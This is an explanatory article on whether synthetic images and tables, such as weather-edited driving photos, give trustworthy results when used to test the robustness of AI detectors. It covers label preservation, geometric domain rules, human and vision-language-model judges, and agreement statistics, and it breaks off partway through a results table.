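# Fidelity of synthetic test data for robustness evaluation of AI systems

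## Synthetic test data and the ways they can mislead

Synthetic test data are inputs that have been rendered, altered or generated rather than recorded directly from the real world. Developers use them to test how an AI system copes with conditions that are rare or dangerous to record, such as heavy snow on a busy road. Results on synthetic inputs are useful only if they carry over to real ones, and inspecting the synthetic inputs rarely reveals whether they will.

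In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add snow to 40 clear-day photographs from car-mounted cameras. They asked for an image "identical in every way to the provided image" apart from the weather, with flakes in the air and snow lying on horizontal surfaces. They did not run a car detector, a program that draws a box around each vehicle in an image, on the results. Suppose an engineer does, and the detector finds a parked car in the original photograph but misses it in the snowy version. What can the engineer conclude about how the detector would perform in real snow?

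If a detector misses a car after an editing tool adds snow to a street image, the miss may reveal a real weakness. Snow hides edges and lowers contrast, and the detector might miss the same car on a real winter morning. But the tool may have painted over the car, in which case the detector was right and the label is wrong. It may also have smeared the bodywork into a texture that no snowfall produces, or added more snow than the street ever gets. The test log records each of these cases as the same missed car.

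The direct way to settle this is to test on real snow. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) uses real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night to test detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. Such photographs are scarce. Foggy Driving, a real fog test set described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), has 101 images.

Both versions of the test are robustness evaluations, which measure how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs change. The *system under test* is the fixed AI model, or the larger system containing it, whose robustness is in question. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), for example, the tested networks, one of which predicts a steering angle, keep the same weights, preprocessing and settings throughout, so any change in output has to come from a change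 in the image. The *target environment* is the set of real conditions the conclusion is about. For the engineer, that means snowy streets as the car's own camera will record them.

### How people make synthetic inputs

The simplest method applies a hand-written rule to the pixels of a real photograph. Software libraries such as imgaug and albumentations add noise to imitate rain or snow and darken the image to imitate night. One common rule, gamma correction, scales each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power. With an exponent of 2, a mid-grey of 0.5 falls to 0.25 while a bright 0.9 only falls to 0.81, which darkens the shadows but keeps lamps bright. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) adds snowflakes to the image with a ready-made albumentations function.

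Some rules have physics behind them. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of German street photographs with added fog, uses the Koschmieder model, which mixes the colour of each object with the colour of the fog:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the object's colour on a clear day, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps about 55% of its own colour, and a car 100 metres away keeps about 5%. The rule therefore needs the distance to every point in the picture, and errors in those distances put the fog in the wrong place.

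A simulator starts from a three-dimensional model instead of a photograph. The engineer builds the street, places the cars, sets the light and weather, and positions a virtual camera, and the software computes what the camera would record. Because the software has the position of every object, it can produce the labels along with the picture. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), on the robotics simulator of that name, gives accurate labels and control over the mix of scenes as main reasons to use simulation. The labels still need checking. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, rendered 254 test scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, each in ordinary daylight, rain, fog and darkness. They had to filter out "ghost boxes", labels for objects hidden behind something else, and had to leave out snow because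 CARLA could not render it.

Gurbindo and colleagues added snow by generative editing, which usually relies on a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding noise to images in small steps until only noise is left, and teaching a network to undo the steps. To edit a photograph, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the photograph and a written instruction. Because it redraws the whole picture, objects in the original, such as a parked car, may be missing from the result. Gurbindo and colleagues gave two instructions in sequence, one for snowy weather and one for falling flakes, and kept the edits weak to limit invented content. They then checked the results by hand and discarded images with missing objects or extreme changes. Of the 4,247 edits per condition, they discarded 448 for snow and 1,266 for fog.

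*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which concerns military vehicles, lists recognisable types of fault: invented vehicles, deformed silhouettes, incomplete rendering and merged objects. In one case, the instruction asked for camouflage netting, and the edited image left out the vehicle's gun barrel.

Generating test images from a text description requires no source photograph. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to create aerial views of vehicles. A language model turned a random combination of attributes (scene type, season, weather, number and colour of vehicles) into a prompt, an image generator produced a picture from it, and a third model recorded which attributes the picture actually showed. Images made this way have no labels, so two vision-language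 models, which take images and text together, proposed 53,885 bounding boxes around vehicles, and a human checker approved 58.5% of them.

The last method puts a virtual object into a real recording. An inpainting model fills a masked patch of a street photograph with, say, an animal, and leaves the rest unchanged. That keeps the background real but creates a seam that a detector might react to. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports controls for this, in which detectors also ran on plain white and grey ovals and on patches that the generator had filled with only background. Engineers do something similar on test tracks, where a physical car drives among virtual traffic.

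### Realism and fidelity

*Realism* is how closely an input resembles real data to a human or automated judge. *Fidelity* is how accurately it reproduces stated properties of the target environment that matter for the test. Someone has to state those properties for each test. For a car detector tested on snowy scenes, they would include where the cars are, how large they appear, and how much of each car the snow hides.

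A synthetic image can look realistic but fail to preserve the original content, or the reverse. One fog edit in the study by Ruck and colleagues had convincing fog that thickened with distance, but the editor had removed a black car and a white van from the original street. The rule-based libraries tended to keep the content but make the image look artificial. When automated judges rejected an imgaug picture, 97.5% of the classified reasons concerned artificial appearance alone, and none concerned changed content alone. For the OpenAI editor, 74% concerned changed content alone. Someone who picks the tool with more realistic images may therefore be picking the one that more often makes the original labels wrong. Rule-based snow is also risky for testing how a system handles snow, because it keeps the cars in place but gets the snow wrong.

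An image can also look real to people without being equivalent to a real one for a network. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers used image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. Many of the results were photorealistic, but a deep network could still tell them from the originals very easily. In *Beyond Pixel Similarity* (2026), Keen, Fraz and Berns took detectors trained on real sonar images, ran them on generated ones, and concluded that standard pixel-by-pixel similarity scores may not consistently capture the kind of realism the task needs.

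The meaning of "fidelity" varies between fields, which causes some confusion. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) and *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) both use it for statistical resemblance to real data, without reference to a particular test. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) separates measures that refer to the system under test from those that don't.

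The diversity of a set of inputs is how much of the relevant variation the set contains. Researchers often measure it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an input. Inputs with similar content usually get similar embeddings, so researchers can compare two images, or thousands, by the distances between their embeddings.

A generator may not produce the variety it is asked for. When Panev and colleagues edited their aerial images to even out the mix of conditions, the balance of seasons and scene types improved, but the weather became more lopsided, with a spread almost twice as large as before. They suspect that the generator could not produce certain combinations. A varied set can also be wrong throughout, for example if it shows many different streets but the snow is unrealistic in the same way in all of them.

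Robustness is a property of the system being tested, not of the test data. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, defines it as stability under changes and notes that it does not by itself establish correspondence with reality. For example, a detector that remains stable across a thousand poor imitations of snow is robust to those imitations, but not necessarily to real snow.

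### False alarms and missed failures

A synthetic test can be wrong in two ways. It can produce a *false alarm*, where the system fails on a synthetic input but not in the corresponding real case, or a *missed failure*, where the system fails in the real case but not on the synthetic input. Counting these errors requires *matched pairs*, each made up of a real and a synthetic input that show the same scene, such as the same snowy street.

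| | Detector fails on real snow | Detector succeeds on real snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails on synthetic snow | 18 | 12 (false alarms) | 30 |
| Detector succeeds on synthetic snow | 12 (missed failures) | 158 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The synthetic and real tests both give a failure rate of 15%, but 12 of the 30 synthetic failures are false, and the synthetic test missed 12 of the 30 real ones. Comparing only the failure rates would hide these errors because they cancel out. The synthetic result is exactly right about how often the detector fails in snow, but an engineer who used it to identify which situations cause failures would be wrong two times in five.

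False alarms waste engineering time, which Lambertenghi and colleagues describe as effort spent on artefacts of the simulator instead of defects in the system. False alarms do further harm if an engineer retrains the detector to cope with fake snow, or rejects a good detector because of it. Missed failures produce what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and the system goes on the road with a fault that the test should have caught. Missing a failure is plainly the worse error for a car, but it might not be for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

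False alarms are also easier to find than missed failures. The engineer can look for false alarms by going through the 30 synthetic failures and asking whether real snow would do the same. The missed failures are among the 170 successes, which few people have a reason to open, and opening them would not help much. Only real data can reveal these failures, because nothing in a synthetic picture shows what the detector would have done with the real one.

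Tests in a simulator tend to miss failures when the simulated conditions are easier than real ones, and to raise false alarms when they are harder. A single generator can cause both errors, for example by making snow too thick on the road and too thin on the cars. Researchers call the difference between a synthetic observation or behaviour and its real counterpart the *reality gap*.

### Copying a scene and changing one

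In the table, we assumed that every synthetic street had a matching real one. Some tests do have such pairs. For example, Virtual KITTI 2 is a rendered copy of real drives from the KITTI driving dataset, and its virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame. If the system under test steers left on a real frame but goes straight on the rendered copy, an engineer can compare the two frames to look for the reason.

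The snowy street from the beginning is a different kind of test, a stress test, which deliberately changes a scene to see how much change the system can tolerate. Stress tests are popular because they isolate causes. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses synthetic drone scenes in clear and adverse versions with identical content, so a lower score must come from the change in appearance. Every adverse condition lowered the average score, and the detectors' errors were mostly missed drones, seldom false detections. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) varies weather and light together over a fixed set of street scenes to map the combinations in which each detector still reaches a required score.

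The reasoning holds only if the edit changes nothing but the intended factor. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, argue for varying a single factor while holding all others fixed. A generative editor may change other factors too. In one of Panev's examples, the instruction was to turn a cloudy scene sunny, but the cars also changed position and colour. A drop in score on that image would be weak evidence about the effect of sunshine.

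Even when an edit is perfectly clean, the stress test compares the edited street with the unedited one, so it measures the effect of the edit, which may differ from the effect of real snow. No photograph exists to check this directly, because it never snowed on that street at that moment. The driving dataset ACDC comes close, since it pairs each bad-weather photograph with a normal-condition view of the same place, but the traffic in the two views differs. A partial remedy is to have the same generator first copy scenes where real snow was recorded. If the detector responds alike to the copies and the originals, there is some reason to trust the generator on new scenes, though less so the more they differ from the copied ones.

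### Why good training data can make a bad test

Most work on synthetic data is about training, and its lessons do not transfer to testing. Realism is often not the goal in training. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation improved detectors' performance on real images more than improving visual realism did. Domain randomisation, an established technique, deliberately gives objects random textures and lighting in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, notes that even outright implausible data can benefit a model.

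Odd images can be used for training because the developer then tests the model on real ones, and if the odd images did harm, the score drops. Gurbindo and colleagues checked their snow edits this way. On real snow, a detector called Faster R-CNN improved from 0.413 to 0.435 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) after training with edited weather, while two versions of another detector, YOLO, did not improve. When the test images themselves are generated, errors in them make the result wrong, and no later step corrects it. Faster R-CNN's small gain shows that the detector learned something useful from the edits but leaves open whether a score on edited snow would match a score on real snow, so it does not justify using the same edits as test images.

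*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* reports experiments with photorealistic copies in which models constructed as worst cases did well on synthetic images and poorly on real ones. Such models would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run, but they show that selecting models on synthetic data alone cannot rule out this weakness.

Synthetic tests can still work. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, compared a detector trained only on daytime driving images with one trained on both day and night images. On a test set of 1,000 day images and only 100 night images, the day-only detector scored slightly higher, at 0.467 against 0.462. The day-and-night detector scored higher once the test set included additional night images, whether these were synthetic ones made from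 the day images (0.417 against 0.403) or real ones (0.443 against 0.427). The synthetic images therefore led to the right choice of detector, although both scores were about 0.025 lower than with real night images, a larger difference than the one between the detectors.

Synthetic images need to match real ones much more closely for testing than for training. Hashemi and colleagues found that general-purpose generators with hand-written prompts did very poorly for test images, but a generator fine-tuned on real day and night photographs from the same dataset worked. An engineer whose target environment has hardly ever been photographed lacks the images to fine-tune a generator this way.

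## Checking labels, geometry and domain rules

Some checks on a synthetic input don't require photographs of the target environment. For example, an engineer can compare the snowy street with the clear-day original to see whether the parked car is still there and its label is still correct. A scene can also have correct labels but be impossible, such as one with two cars of the same model side by side, one twice as tall as the other. A usable test input must have a correct label and show a scene that could occur in the target environment.

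*Label preservation* means that the correct answer for an input stays correct after an edit. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) restyles images from a driving simulator to test networks that steer a car. It leaves out conditions that would call for different driving, such as snow, because a slippery road may need a different steering angle even when its shape stays the same. Adding snow could therefore change the correct answer for a steering network but not for a car detector.

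### Generators that change the answer

Much of the evidence on label preservation comes from test generators, programs that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. A generator typically starts from an image with a known label, such as a house number 5, and keeps changing it until the classifier gives a different answer. It then records a failure, assuming the image still shows a 5. But the classifier's answer can also change because the generator has turned the 5 into a 6, which makes the original label wrong. The rate of wrong labels from these generators is therefore a poor guide to the rate from a tool that only adds weather effects.

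*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five generators on three collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and everyday photographs (ImageNet). Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either named what it showed or marked it as not belonging to the collection. If they disagreed about whether an image belonged, the researchers dropped it. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This is a weaker requirement than realism, since a crudely edited photograph of a dog is still valid if people can tell that it shows a dog.

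On average, people judged 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers to be valid images. For ImageNet, the figure ranged from 60% to 100% depending on the tool. The images kept their original labels much less often, and only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. The most extreme case was Sinvad, a tool that alters the compressed code from which a generative model draws an image. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those kept their label. One that should have been a 5 had become a 1. An engineer who didn't check the labels would have counted the images whose digit had changed as classifier errors.

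DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to the pixels of an existing image, had the highest share of valid images overall and kept the label of 99% of the handwritten digits. Its weakness is a lack of novelty, because each image is a slightly noisy copy of one the engineer already has. Although the noise is faint, half of its valid house numbers lost their label, perhaps because the original photographs are tiny and hard to read.

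Having people look at every image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. It learns from the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The two validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

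That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every image would have matched people about 90% of the time. The published counts cover 914 images on which both people agreed, and people rejected only 95 of them. Of those 95, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of the images they caught came from a single tool, DeepJanus, which drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines. DAIV rejected all 76 of those outlines and SelfOracle rejected 75, although people could read 46 of them. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. They measure how closely an image resembles the training data without using its label, so a 5 that has been changed into a clear 1 passes easily even though it is still labelled 5.

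Diffusion models have improved image quality, but not always label accuracy. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used a similar design with 364 people and ran the same search on three types of generative model, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for each task. The table gives Stable Diffusion's results for the larger of the two step sizes tested.

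| Subject | Apparent failures found | Valid, according to both people | Valid and still showing the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 4 of the 95 apparent failures on house numbers were usable, compared with 63 of 73 for pizzas. Because the rate varies so much, an engineer has to check a sample of their own images instead of relying on a published rate. An older type of generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), did better on house numbers than the more advanced one, with 15 usable images from 83 apparent failures.

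*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that tries to preserve the original image while searching for failures. For each image, HyNeA trains an added copy of part of a diffusion model to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer while changing the pixels as little as possible. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original object, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion tool and 29% for a GAN-based tool. This evidence is thin because only 20 people gave usable responses, their agreement was modest (0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they saw the earlier diffusion tool's images only for pizzas and teddy bears. Even at 79%, about one in five reported failures is suspect because the image may no longer show the original object.

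### A cracked insulator has to stay cracked

Weather edits can also leave an image that no longer matches its label, even though they involve no search for failures. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with SmartInside AI, which detects defects in power-grid equipment. The company wanted to know how well its system, developed on photographs from South Korea, would work in Canadian weather. It started with 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles and added fog, rain and snow at three strengths each, using InstructPix2Pix, the editor that Gurbindo and colleagues used for snow.

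Two trained labellers rejected images with missing equipment, invented objects or heavy distortion. They did not know enough about power grids to tell whether a defect was still present after the edit, so the company's experts checked every image the labellers had passed. The edit could not add or remove a defect, such as a crack in an insulator. Of the 6,493 images on which the labellers had agreed, 54.2% were valid. Without the experts, any image that had lost its crack would have gone into the test with the wrong label. The same problem arises when an edit erases a lesion from a medical scan.

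Ghobari and colleagues then tried to reduce the work. Their program computes 13 measures of similarity between the original and the edited image, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether the edit is valid. A person labels the images for which the prediction is uncertain, and those labels are used to train the classifier further. On the power-grid images, it reached 96% accuracy with people labelling about a fifth of the set, and 99% with people labelling 43%. On a public set of small photographs, reaching 96% required labels for nearly half the images. The researchers used existing labels in place of a person's answers, so accuracy may be somewhat lower with real users, who make mistakes. Similarity measures for whole images also seem unlikely to reliably detect the loss of a hairline crack, which covers very few pixels.

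One of their rejected examples shows how an image can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. The edit produced a white-out so dense that even an expert could not have found a defect, so the image counted as invalid, although white-outs do occur in Canada. The image is useless for testing defect detection because nobody can state the right answer, but it might be ideal for testing whether the system detects that its view is obscured.

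### Writing rules for a road scene

A *domain rule* is a constraint that real data in a field satisfy. To check thousands of images, the engineer needs rules that a program can evaluate.

Lane continuity requires the road to stay where it was after a weather edit. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* tests this with a segmentation network, which marks every pixel of the original and edited images as road or not road. The program scores the overlap between the two results from 0 to 1 and discards edits that score below 0.9. This catches edits that widen the road or bend a straight road to the left. For 87 pairs of images, at least two thirds of the human participants agreed on whether the road was the same. The program accepted 3 of the 23 pairs that people judged to show different roads and rejected 16 of the 64 that they judged to show the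 same road.

The study describes the 3 wrongly accepted pairs as 3% of cases, but they are 13% of the faulty edits, which is the figure that matters to someone relying on the filter. Rejecting good edits only wastes computing time. The researchers picked half of the original sample from images their program had rejected, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often the editors go wrong. The rule also counts lane markings as road, so an editor could erase them without changing the score. A test of lane-keeping would need another rule for the markings.

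Object size against distance takes a little geometry. With a level camera on a flat road, the horizon in the picture marks the camera's own height at every distance. An object's real height therefore follows from two measurements in the image:

H = c · h / b

Here c is the height of the camera above the road, h is the object's height in pixels, and b is the number of pixels from the horizon down to the point where the object touches the road. Greater distance shrinks h and b by the same factor, so distance cancels out. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres up and a car's wheels touch the road 60 pixels below the horizon. If the car is 60 pixels tall, its calculated height is 1.5 metres, which is normal. If the editor redraws it at 120 pixels without moving the wheels, its calculated height is 3 metres, and the program flags it.

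The sun's rays are practically parallel, so upright objects on flat ground cast parallel shadows. In a photograph, these shadows meet at one point on the horizon when extended, unless they run straight across the picture, in which case they stay parallel. The program draws a line from the foot of each lamp post or pedestrian through the tip of its shadow and checks whether the lines meet at roughly the same point. This rule fails at night, when every street lamp casts its own shadows. A simpler rule is that a street under a thick snow cloud should not have the crisp shadows of the sunny original.

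All these rules have exceptions, so it makes sense to run them on real photographs first. If the size rule flags 4% of real cars because the city is hilly, only a rate well above 4% among edited images suggests a fault in the editor.

### Generated images and projective geometry

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, considered hand-drawn perspective lines impractical at scale and trained three classifiers to tell generated images from real photographs by their geometry. Each classifier received only geometric information derived from the image, not the image itself. The first used the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the second used straight line segments. The third used a perspective field, a map that estimates how each part of the image is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

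The training set combined real indoor and outdoor photographs with images that Kandinsky 3 generated from captions of such photographs. Generated images often have telltale textures or colours. To exclude the influence of these cues, the researchers also trained an ordinary pixel-based classifier and focused on the images that it misclassified or was unsure about.

The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The geometry classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across the test sets. On indoor images where the pixel-based classifier scored close to chance, at 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82. The classifiers also worked on images from several generators they had not been trained on, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe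 Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

Maps of the regions that most influenced the classifiers showed recognisable errors. In one image of a room, the perspective looked plausible but two chairs cast shadows from different light sources. In one street scene, the shadows of pedestrians on the right pointed in a different direction from those on the left. Shadows and perspective often failed separately, so an engineer who checks only one kind of geometry will miss many errors. For about a quarter of the indoor images from Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective classifiers both classified the image as generated while the shadow classifier classified it as real.

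However, an AUC measures how well two populations can be told apart, not the share of images that contain an error, and the populations may differ in harmless ways. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines and shadows also separated generated from real images better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. But a room can have unusually few straight lines without breaking any rule. A real error may also matter to some tests and not others. A misplaced vanishing point on a distant building may not affect a car detector, but it could cause errors in a system that uses perspective to estimate distance.

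### Newer models and moving scenes

The generators in that study date from around 2023, but *ControlVP* (2025) still describes misaligned vanishing points as a prominent problem in models such as Stable Diffusion, especially in pictures of buildings. To correct them, it gives the generator the building's outlines as a guide and penalises edges that don't match the perspective.

For video, much more recent models have been tested, and errors are common. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), people examined videos from five leading generators and found at least one visible error of contact, force, timing or causality in 83.3% of those with an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of those with a first-person viewpoint. The benchmark favours scenes with obvious physical interactions, so the error rate might be lower for scenes such as a quiet street.

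Objects in generated videos are usually right, but the physics is less accurate. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores videos separately for objects, actions and physics. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects but 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *PVBench* (2026) compared six current models and found that some that led on visual quality ranked lower on physics. Scores for collisions, forces and energy were consistently low.

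Checking a synthetic driving video frame by frame will therefore miss some faults. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and stops within 10 metres, every frame could look perfect, but the deceleration is v²/2d = 400/20 = 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice what tyres can achieve on dry asphalt. A braking system that fails to react in time has failed a test that would not occur on a real road. The size rule gives the distance to a car of known height in each frame if the engineer knows the camera's focal length, so it can supply the distances for this check.

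### Tables of records

Rules for tables are easier to write, and a program can check them exactly. In hospital records, for example, a patient's discharge date cannot be earlier than the admission date. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, collected such rules for six real datasets, with between 4 and 31 rules for each. In WiDS, a dataset of hospital patients, one rule was that a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level cannot be lower than the lowest.

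They then trained five generators on each dataset and counted the records that broke at least one rule. The rates were between 3% and 11% on a dataset of web addresses, and between 78% and 99.9% on the hospital data. On a set of loan records, every record from the WGAN generator broke a rule, compared with 3.9% of those from TVAE. In 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, more than half of the records broke at least one rule.

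Such rates are partly due to the number of rules. If a dataset had 31 rules and a generator broke each one independently in 5% of records, about 80% of its records would break at least one. A generator can reproduce each column well, and most relationships between columns fairly well, and still produce very few records that could exist in reality.

Stoian and colleagues repair the records with a constraint layer, an extra step after the generator. The layer processes the columns in a fixed order. For each column, it calculates the lowest and highest values the rules allow, given the values in the columns already processed, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit.

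In their two-column example, x₁ must be at least as large as x₂, and x₂ must be greater than 5, so x₁ must also be greater than 5. The layer derives such implied rules in advance, because otherwise it might set x₁ to a value that leaves no valid value for x₂. If the generator produces x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3 to 5.1, taking 0.1 as the smallest step above a strict limit. If both values are 3, it raises both to 5.1.

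The layer reduced violations to zero for every generator and dataset, as the mathematics guarantees. It can be part of the generator during training or correct the generator's output afterwards. Training with the layer gave slightly better data in nearly all comparisons, presumably because the generator learns to follow the rules instead of relying on the correction.

A record can satisfy the domain rules and still be unrealistic. Suppose a generator produces a patient who is admitted on 12 March and discharged on 9 March. If the layer sets the admission date first, it moves the discharge to 12 March, which creates a same-day stay. If a fifth of the records have this fault, a fifth of the repaired records become same-day stays, and a system that forecasts demand for beds is tested on a population that no hospital has. The repair can also make a label wrong, as when a record marked "long stay"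 now has a stay of zero days.

Repairing errors isn't always desirable, either. Real hospital tables contain typing errors, so a test of how a system copes with these errors should include impossible dates about as often as real tables do.

The layer also enforces only rules that someone has written down and that can be expressed as linear inequalities. A record of a 90-year-old on a maternity ward would pass a rule that checks only the order of dates. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell synthetic records from real ones. Before any repair, the classifiers' average AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the generator. For generators trained with the constraint layer, the range was 0.90 to 0.94, so the synthetic records were almost as easy to recognise as before, although none of them broke a rule any more.

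## Judging realism with people and vision-language models

An edited street image can keep every car in place and have correct perspective, yet its snow can look like television static. Nobody has a formula for what snow looks like, so engineers ask a person or a vision-language model whether the image could be a real photograph. The result depends heavily on how the engineers set up the question.

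### Setting up the judgement

The wording of the question put to judges matters most. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people saw one portrait at a time and answered "real" or "AI". That question measures whether judges can spot any trace of the generator, including traces that a car detector would ignore. An engineer who cares about snow would do better to ask whether the image looks like a photo taken in snow, and to ask separately whether the scene has changed. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) splits the question further. Its raters score generated driving videos from 1 to 10 separately for vehicle realism, pedestrian realism and physical plausibility, among other qualities, so a video with convincing cars that pass through each other loses points for physical plausibility, not vehicle realism.

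Another option is to show two images and ask which is more realistic. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, showed 22 people clear street photographs, each with two artificially foggy versions of equal density. One fog came from their own program and the other from an older dataset. Without knowing which was which, the participants picked the new fog in 93% of 440 choices. None of the images showed real fog, so the result only ranks the two fogs against each other, and both could look unrealistic.

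Tests of realism need real photographs as controls because judges reject some of those too. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs, and 72% of them mistook one real photograph for a generated image. Without this control, an engineer whose synthetic images were accepted as real 74% of the time might conclude that a quarter of them were faulty, even though real photographs did no better. The choice of images also affects the score. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people, but Pavão had selected the images to be difficult.

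Judges can accept or reject an image, or grade it. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used grades. Their editor inserted obstacles such as fallen trees into driving photographs, and five people rated the realism of 250 edited images from 1 to 5, mixed with 75 real photographs of unusual road situations. The edited images averaged 4.31 and the real ones 4.58. A yes-or-no question could easily have missed this difference, since 91% of the edited images had a median score of at least 4 for both realism and plausibility. The edited images had already passed six rounds of human review, so the ratings exclude the ones reviewers rejected. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports an even smaller gap for images from a driving simulator, with 100 people giving simulated roads an average rating of 3.89 and real ones 3.98.

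An accept-or-reject answer is cruder, but it matches the engineer's decision about whether to keep the image. Some fields also need expert judges, such as radiologists for medical scans.

### Measuring agreement

If two judges disagree about most images, at least one of them is a poor guide. But raw agreement can mislead when most answers are the same, as it did for Riccio and Tonella's automated validators. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

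κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of images the judges agree on, and Pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges look at 100 snow edits. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%. Each accepts 70% overall, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

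Now suppose they look at 100 real snow photographs. Both accept the same 90, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%, more than before, but chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa is highly sensitive to this kind of imbalance between accepted and rejected images, and that kappa values are not reliably comparable across studies.

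Kappa also has several valid versions, which can give very different values for the same votes. Mohamed and Huang report 0.75 for their fog study, using a version that sets chance agreement at one half. If they had calculated chance from how often people picked each fog, kappa would have been roughly 0.05, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

### Forty streets and six editors

Besides snow, Ruck and colleagues added fog, rain and night to their 40 clear-day photographs. The photographs are from ACDC, a driving dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded in Switzerland. It has 4,006 images, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. To find matching clear-weather views, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same routes again and compared GPS positions.

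Six image editors changed the photographs: two rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations, and four generative editors from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Alibaba (Qwen) and Black Forest Labs (Flux). Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the results. Each received the original alongside the edit and accepted the edit only if the weather or darkness looked realistic and the rest of the scene was unchanged, apart from anything the new conditions would naturally hide. This gave about 480 judgements per editor. Ruck and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers partly because scores from language models tend to cluster around a few values.

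The best generative editor, Qwen, had an acceptance rate of 0.948, compared with 0.263 for the best rule-based library, imgaug. The judges also looked at 40 real ACDC photographs for each condition.

| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.975 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.958 |
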